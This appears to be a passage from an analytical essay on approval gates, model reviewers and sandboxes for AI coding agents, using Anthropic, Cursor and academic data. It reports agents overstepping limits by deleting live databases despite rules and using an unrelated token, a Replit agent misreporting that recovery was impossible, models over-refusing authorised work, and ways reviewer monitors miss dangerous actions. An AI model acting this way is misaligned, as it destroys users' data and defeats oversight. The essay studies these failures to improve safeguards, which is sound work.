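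A human decision does not guarantee accountability either. Nobody was held to blame for the 290 deaths caused by the *Vincennes*, although it was known who had turned the firing key. Fogarty's inquiry found no negligence or culpable conduct aboard the ship, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody in the navy would face discipline. The defence secretary's memorandum in the US Department of Defense file shows that he also ordered Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

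The senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 could make responsibility clearer, because they require particular officials to accept the risk before anyone uses the weapon. For defensive systems exempt from those reviews, a government could require a named officer to approve the classification criteria for each deployment and to review them whenever conditions changed. Before the first Patriot fired, such an officer would have had reason to ask how many friendly aircraft would be flying near it.

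## Asking a person to approve each action of an AI agent

Per-action approval ought to work better for a programmer's AI agent than in air defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question its computer, while a programmer whose agent asks permission to run a command can usually take as long as he likes, and loses only a little time if he wrongly refuses. But an agent may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day, nearly always about something harmless, and many people stop reading the requests.

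### How a coding agent acts

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run software. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The AI model proposes an action, for example opening a file, changing some lines or running a command. The surrounding program carries it out and sends the result back to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. This continues until the model finishes the task, asks the user a question or cannot proceed.

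Changing a file is usually reversible, because programmers keep their projects under version control, which stores earlier versions. But the command "git reset --hard" discards changes that the programmer has not yet stored there. It does no harm if he has stored everything, but otherwise it may destroy a day's work.

A person who sees only a command may not be able to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes "make clean && make", a routine instruction to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one of the paper's two example projects, it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in the other it deletes the source code and its whole history.

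### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What happens before an action runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | A person approves or rejects it | People stop reading |
| Allowed list | Actions on the list run, and the agent asks about the rest | Broad entries let almost anything through |
| Sealed test environment | Nothing, but the agent cannot reach anything outside | Much useful work needs a network or a live system |
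| Model review | A second AI model allows or blocks it | The model may misjudge what the user agreed to |
| No review | Nothing | Nobody stops a mistake |

Much of the published data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until 2026 it normally asked the user before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but acknowledges that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

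Many users therefore weakened the checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed any program in Python or a similar language, and such a program can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with no permission checks. Lists of forbidden actions can also fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites a user's complaint that Claude Code's list did not work whenever a command gave a file's full path.

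A sandbox is a sealed environment that protects everything outside it. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, points out that somebody has to configure each new capability, and that any task that needs network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't help when the whole purpose of an action is to affect something outside it, such as emailing a customer.

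In model review, which Anthropic calls auto mode, a second model checks actions that simple rules have not already allowed. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. The March design also withheld text the agent had read in files or on web pages, because an attacker might have hidden instructions there. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

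Cursor, which makes a programming tool with its own agents, instead lets its reviewer open files in the project, so the reviewer can check what a script does before allowing the agent to run it (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). This gives the reviewer better information but probably also exposes it to more text written to mislead it.

### How often people let agents run unchecked

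Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records of millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still supervising, but in a different way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five roles that a user can take, from operator to observer. These users seem to be moving from the fourth role, approver, to the fifth, observer.

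Someone watching an agent can correct it when it goes in the wrong direction, but cannot undo a command that deleted a database in one second. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. They interrupt most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent is slow or doing too much (17%). These are good reasons to interrupt, but they have little to do with preventing irreversible harm.

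The same study estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 actions from the service through which other companies use its models, and had Claude itself judge whether each was irreversible, based on the instructions and conversation that came with it.

This is a rough estimate. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying conversations, so they checked Claude's judgments against internal data where they could. Claude often could not distinguish real actions from tests. Sampling single actions also heavily weights long programming jobs with many small edits, so an agent that mainly sends messages or makes payments would have a much higher share. The people in this sample were not the Claude Code users whose approval habits the study measured.

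If about 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, someone who approves every action will see roughly 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one. Some reversible actions can still do harm, but with that ratio it is not surprising that people start approving requests without reading them.

An independent survey suggests that general carelessness does not explain why people approve actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, questioned 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not. The sample was not random and the developers described their own habits, but the contrast between how they treat code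 and actions is believable, because they expect to answer for the code, while a command can expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made model review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the default on every plan in later versions. Anthropic justified the change partly by reporting that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in its March article.

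A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person would approve 97% of all requests. Researchers have to show people dangerous requests to find out how they respond to them.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research firm. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its reviewing model. It published the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

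| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the model stopped 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, only 6 more than the model stopped alone. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Some commands may have looked harmless to both, in which case adding a person gives even less protection than that person's own catch rate suggests.

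The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the model's rate stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because they had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a paid study could do real damage. A reviewing model should also find clearly dangerous commands the easiest to catch. The trial is good evidence that people who click through requests catch very little, but it does not measure how well a worried engineer checks a change to their company's database.

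Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with model review. But users chose which arrangement to use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions contain riskier work and would show a higher rate of harmful actions even if people were checking well.

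Anthropic and Cursor are both defending their own product choices. They sell agents that are more useful if they stop less often, and Vorwerck, writing on Anthropic's website, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic has published some unflattering results, which makes its other figures more credible, but it designed the trial and chose what to report.

Simon Willison, an independent developer, has asked for more outside confirmation of one of Anthropic's claims. The company had commissioned a test in which attackers tried to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material it read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the company's newest models with model review switched on. This result shows little about how well the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the company's latest models without it.

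Some outside evidence supports the finding that people approve bad actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by a researcher named Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. But rules that people wrote in advance blocked fewer such actions than either per-action approval or review by a model. Replacing many small decisions with one general rule does not help if the user cannot foresee what the rule will allow.

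### What the reviewing model misses

Anthropic's March article reports that the reviewer missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The lower rate in Anthropic's August trial, 11%, does not prove that the reviewer had improved, because the commands in that trial were meant to look clearly dangerous.

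The March figures also show what Anthropic gave up to avoid interruptions. The reviewer works in two stages, a quick filter and then more careful reasoning about whatever the filter flags:

| | Dangerous actions missed | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

An action goes ahead if either stage allows it. As in Sah and Stiglitz's model, a second chance to approve means fewer wrong refusals but more wrong approvals. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. At the March rates, the full reviewer would let 17 of the dangerous actions through and block about 400 harmless ones. The quick filter alone would let only about 7 dangerous actions through but block nearly 8,500 harmless ones.

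The second arrangement would be intolerable for most work, but it might be the better one for irreversible actions, since an agent that is wrongly blocked can usually just try again. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a company could apply the stricter filter to those alone and interrupt very little work, provided it could identify them reliably.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent test, AmPermBench, which found far more misses where the user's permission was ambiguous, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*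 (2026).

A person can remedy this weakness, because the user knows what he meant, while the reviewing model has to infer it. In March Anthropic admitted that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, model review is "arguably a regression". In August it compared the reviewer with an average user who clicks through requests. Both judgments can be right, and the choice between per-action approval and model review depends largely on how carefully the user checks each request. Nobody appears to have published a trial with careful users.

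Cursor's figures measure convenience, so they cannot settle the matter. Gomes and McPeak report that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked. But Gomes and McPeak do not report how many dangerous actions the reviewer lets through, and a reviewer can also reduce interruptions by approving actions it should block.

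Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system, Caper, so that a reviewer would not have to guess what a command will do. Caper saves a copy of a sealed container's contents, runs the command inside the container, and gives a reviewing model a short report of what the command did, such as which files it deleted or which passwords it read. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy. In tests where an innocent-looking tool contained harmful code, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including Anthropic's. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

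Caper's developers built that test, which may have favoured their system, but Caper also did best on a test that others had designed, with 6.7% against at least 14.8%. Caper makes an irreversible action reversible for long enough to inspect it. It cannot do this for anything that leaves the container, so it cuts off the network. It could not, for example, let an agent send an email and then take it back.

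### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action.

Anthropic presents this as evidence that people examine plans more closely, and they probably do. A plan is in ordinary language and describes what the user will get, which he is well placed to judge. He sees it once, before the agent has done anything, when changing course is easy. A request to run a command arrives in the middle of the work, often in technical shorthand, and refusing it delays a task the user wants finished.

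But the two rates measure different things. A user may reject a plan because he prefers another design, without seeing any danger in it. A plan is also more likely to need changing than a routine command is to be dangerous. People would therefore reject more plans than commands even if they read both equally carefully, so the gap does not show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

It is still worth asking the user to approve the plan, because that is when they can best settle the questions that the reviewing model gets wrong. If the plan names what the agent will delete or overwrite, and what it will send to whom, the user's agreement is no longer ambiguous. Approving a plan and leaving the steps to the agent is much like mission command.

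A plan cannot cover everything, since the agent learns more as it works, so it makes sense for the agent to ask again before doing something irreversible that the plan did not clearly include. Some users already work this way. Besides the Gusto engineer, Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health who does not let the reviewer approve messages to other people. Anthropic recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its testers did so badly in the trial. That advice is consistent with the trial only if people pay much more attention when they have chosen to check a few important actions.

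Asking for approval less often will probably not be enough, because the testers approved many dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Each request also has to show what the user would lose. "Delete 14 shared branches, three of which colleagues changed this week" is much harder to approve by reflex than a line of code that does the same thing.

Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that approval requests show more clearly whether an action is reversible. They also recommend letting users choose whether to refuse a single action or rule out a whole approach. Someone who refuses one command for deleting customer records usually does not want the agent to find another command that deletes them. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may have just been tired.

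For a few actions, Anthropic no longer relies on the user clicking to approve. Its reviewer is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user has agreed to. A user who wants this done has to leave auto mode or run the command himself. Typing the command takes longer than clicking a button, and when the action can't be undone, the extra half-minute may be a better safeguard than another request for approval.

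## What an AI agent should do before an irreversible action

Approval protects only against actions that an agent submits for approval. In two well-documented accidents, agents deleted live databases without asking, even though their users had given them rules that should have prevented the deletions.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent always to show him proposed changes before making them. After the deletion, the agent told him that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already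 described a rollback that covered database changes.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, lost its database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. It did this with an access token it found in an unrelated file and one request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

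Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers spent a Saturday reconstructing their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Both agents were able to delete data, though neither had the authority to delete anything. Replit's agent could reach the live database while it was developing a program. PocketOS had created its token only to manage web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. Crane blamed Railway for offering no narrower tokens. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process did not make it obvious which one to choose.

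Both providers responded by reducing the irreversible actions an agent can take. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, and it extended this to deletions that programs request directly. An undo period works even if the agent and its user are both wrong, as long as somebody notices in time.

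The accidents also show that an agent may not know which actions are irreversible. Replit's agent treated a recoverable deletion as final. At Railway, whether a deletion could be undone depended on how the customer requested it. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, a Railway employee told another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that a direct request deleted a volume immediately and permanently. An agent therefore has to check what the specific method it is about to use will do, and treat the action as irreversible if it cannot find out.

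Both agents later wrote confessions, which the press quoted widely. These are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain an action will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is the true cause. The rule quoted in the PocketOS confession prohibited destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to manage versions of their code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the agent had to apply the rule's purpose to a case its wording did not cover. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, a rule to ask before deleting live data would not have helped, because the agent did not think it was deleting any.

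### What developers tell their models

The September 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, says a model should act only within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope should cover which goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The model should confirm actions that could have serious consequences before taking them, prefer reversible ones, make backups and try things out in a safe environment.

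Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar view but gives more weight to the delays that interruptions cause. It says Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting during long tasks, for instance by asking a question and doing other work until the answer comes. But it also says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

| | OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Anthropic's constitution |
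|---|---|---|
| When to ask | Before costly actions, and when risks turn out much larger than expected | Before potentially destructive actions |
| When to stop | At the end of the agreed scope, or when told to | When told to, or when the task cannot be done without bypassing a safeguard |
| If nobody answers | Stop when the agreed time limit runs out, unless the user extends it | Continue with other work, and keep any choices clear and reversible |

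Neither document treats silence as consent. The constitution also warns that stopping halfway can do more harm than finishing a task or never starting it, so Claude should raise its doubts early. For example, an agent moving a database should ask before it starts deleting the old copy.

The constitution covers the PocketOS situation quite closely. It tells Claude that when it meets an obstacle in a task, it should be wary of concluding that a safeguard does not apply, and that reporting failure is better than getting around the safeguard. Anthropic had published this guidance three months before a Claude model deleted the database. Developers train their models to follow such documents, but the documents do not physically restrain the models.

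### Whether models ask when they should

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether a model asks when it should. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs meant to differ in one respect. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The proposed action in one scenario is to move a file to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, and in the other it is to delete the file permanently.

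Three computer-science students also judged the scenarios. All three agreed on only 79 of the 156, so there is often no obvious right answer. Ten models each judged every scenario five times. They chose to act between 20% and 59% of the time when most of the students wanted the agent to hold back, and held back between 19% and 29% of the time when most of the students would have let it act.

Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. The true effect may differ, because 13 of the 24 pairs that tested reversibility or the size of the stakes also changed something else.

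The models asked the user much less often when carrying out tasks than they had recommended asking when judging scenarios. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and the rate fell for every model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways. For example, the tasks did not show the model the proposed action, and some models may have chosen a different action that did not require asking. But a developer who tests only a model's judgment may overestimate how often it will ask.

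When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they made the right choice at least 97% of the time, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. This result could be consistent with the Replit accident, in which the agent broke an explicit freeze. If agents break a clear rule once in 10,000 times, a test with a few thousand cases could easily show no violations, while a million real cases would produce about 100. In real use, agents also have to follow rules through long sessions and in situations that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

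Another test, AuthorizationBench, has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. Pochampally reports that the tested agents did so in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and less often when they asked the user first.

### How much asking is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of this choice. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to stop it. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, letting the person decide is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the action could be either good or bad given what the robot knows.

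The advantage depends on the person's judgment. Suppose, as in the earlier example about waiting, that an action gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 10 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth 4. If the approver allows every good action and catches a share k of bad ones, asking is worth 7 − 3(1 − k), or 4 + 3k. The table uses the catch rates of the human testers and the reviewing model in Anthropic's trial, and adds a case in which a bad action loses 100:

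| | Bad action loses 10 | Bad action loses 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never acting | 0 | 0 |
| Acting without asking | 4 | −23 |
| Asking an approver who catches 13.6% of bad actions | 4.41 | −18.9 |
| Asking an approver who catches 89% | 6.67 | 3.7 |
| Asking an approver who catches all of them | 7 | 7 |

With the larger loss, an agent that asks a careless approver and follows the answer does much worse than one that never acts. The careless approver's "yes" raises the chance that the action is good only from 70% to 73%. Asking and then following the answer is better than never acting only if the approver catches more than about 77% of bad actions. So when the possible loss is very large, an agent should not rely on a quick "yes". It should explain what the user could lose and make sure that the user has understood, or decline to act.

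Approvers may also reject good actions. If the careless approver rejects a tenth of them and a bad action loses 10, asking is worth only about 3.7. That is less than acting without permission, so the robot in the model has a reason to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that a robot has less reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes.

Letting an agent act on that calculation would be dangerous, because the 0.7 is its own estimate. An agent that is wrongly certain that an action is good will see no value in asking, and the PocketOS agent may have been in roughly that position. Ryan Carey made this objection more generally in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showing that the robot may stop deferring if its designers gave it mistaken beliefs about what people want. In its constitution, Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine human oversight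 even when Claude is confident in its reasoning.

### A threshold that rises with severity

If an agent asked about everything, the people approving its actions would stop paying attention, and their approval would be nearly worthless. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an institution authorises in advance. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone with more authority or does nothing.

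An action is inside the envelope if the agent is sufficiently confident that it has understood the task, is relying on acceptable evidence, is following a permitted method and has the necessary authority. More severe actions require more confidence. Armesto and Kolb give no formula for this threshold, but a simple one follows from the possible gains and losses. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses L, acting is better than doing nothing only if the chance that the action is good exceeds L/(10 + L). This threshold is 50% for a loss of 10, 91% for a loss of 100 and 99% for a loss of 1,000.

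Their main example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may hold a domestic ticket in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but it must refer an international trip or a larger increase to a person. A hold is reversible, so the agent can secure the seat without committing the company to pay for it. They similarly suggest that a security agent might disconnect a compromised computer but not delete its data.

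They also point out that steps that are each permissible may be dangerous together. A company might let one employee prepare a payment or approve it, but not do both. An agent that checks each step against its envelope could still carry out a prohibited sequence.

This is a conceptual paper, and nobody has yet shown that such an envelope reduces accidents. The envelope's weakness is that somebody has to estimate the agent's confidence. DelegationBench gives some reason to doubt such estimates, because changing only a question's format changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points. Fixed limits, such as the $200 cap, are cruder but do not depend on the model's estimate of itself.

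### Granting permission briefly and taking it back

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends setting an agent's permissions according to the task. An agent could hold standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it would receive access only when needed and for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If it delegated part of the task to another agent, it could pass on only the access that part required. Under these rules, PocketOS would not have had a long-lived token with access to the whole account stored in a file.

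Tomašev and colleagues also propose that if a reversible task goes wrong, the system may give it to another agent, but if an irreversible and important one goes wrong, the system must stop or call a person. This is sensible because, as Abdelwahab observes, agents tend to keep going after a mistake and may make it worse. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people can become a bottleneck, since checking an agent's long chain of reasoning is tiring and errors are easy to miss.

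An agent's permission should also end automatically if a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour, but this may not stop what the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has placed a job in another company's queue and made a reservation there. Even after the user cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that the program has stopped, the job can still run because the other company accepted it before the cancellation.

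Shutting down every program involved might also stop other people's legitimate work. Zhu and Wang instead propose that the system stop issuing permissions for the cancelled task, then tell each outside service to refuse any further action that depends on the old ones. The system would report success only after accounting for every job already sent. If a service did not reply, it would report the result as "indeterminate", so the user would know that some action might still take effect.

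In a small set of tests, a late job still ran when the system only cancelled the task or only withdrew its permission, but not when the outside service also refused it. The method works only if those services cooperate, and it cannot undo what they have already done. A final check on an irreversible action is therefore most useful in the service that carries it out, just before it does so.

### When waiting does harm

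Waiting for approval slows work, which is why many users of coding agents weakened their checks. Models can also be too cautious. Pochampally cites a benchmark, SteerBench-Work, in which models judging proposed actions wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work.

Sometimes doing nothing is irreversible. Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers, and at three in the morning it finds that a disk will be full in 20 minutes. The database will then crash and lose customers' orders. The agent could make room by deleting old log files, but somebody might need them, and nobody is answering its messages.

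An agent that is considering deleting logs to prevent a crash should first look for a reversible step that would buy time, such as moving the logs to another disk. If deletion is the only option, the right choice depends on the expected harm of deleting and of waiting. Suppose the crash would do 50 units of harm, and there is a 10% chance that somebody needs the logs, in which case losing them would do 100. Deleting them then has an expected harm of 10. If a reply in time would avoid both harms, waiting is better only when the chance of getting one is above 80%, and at three in the morning it is probably much lower.

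This is a good argument for giving the agent some authority to delete, but not for letting it decide during an emergency how much authority it has. The company knows in advance that a disk may fill up while its staff are asleep. It could allow the agent to delete logs more than 30 days old if a crash is imminent and neither of the two people it contacted has replied within ten minutes. It could also restrict the agent's access so that even a mistaken agent could delete old logs but not the database.
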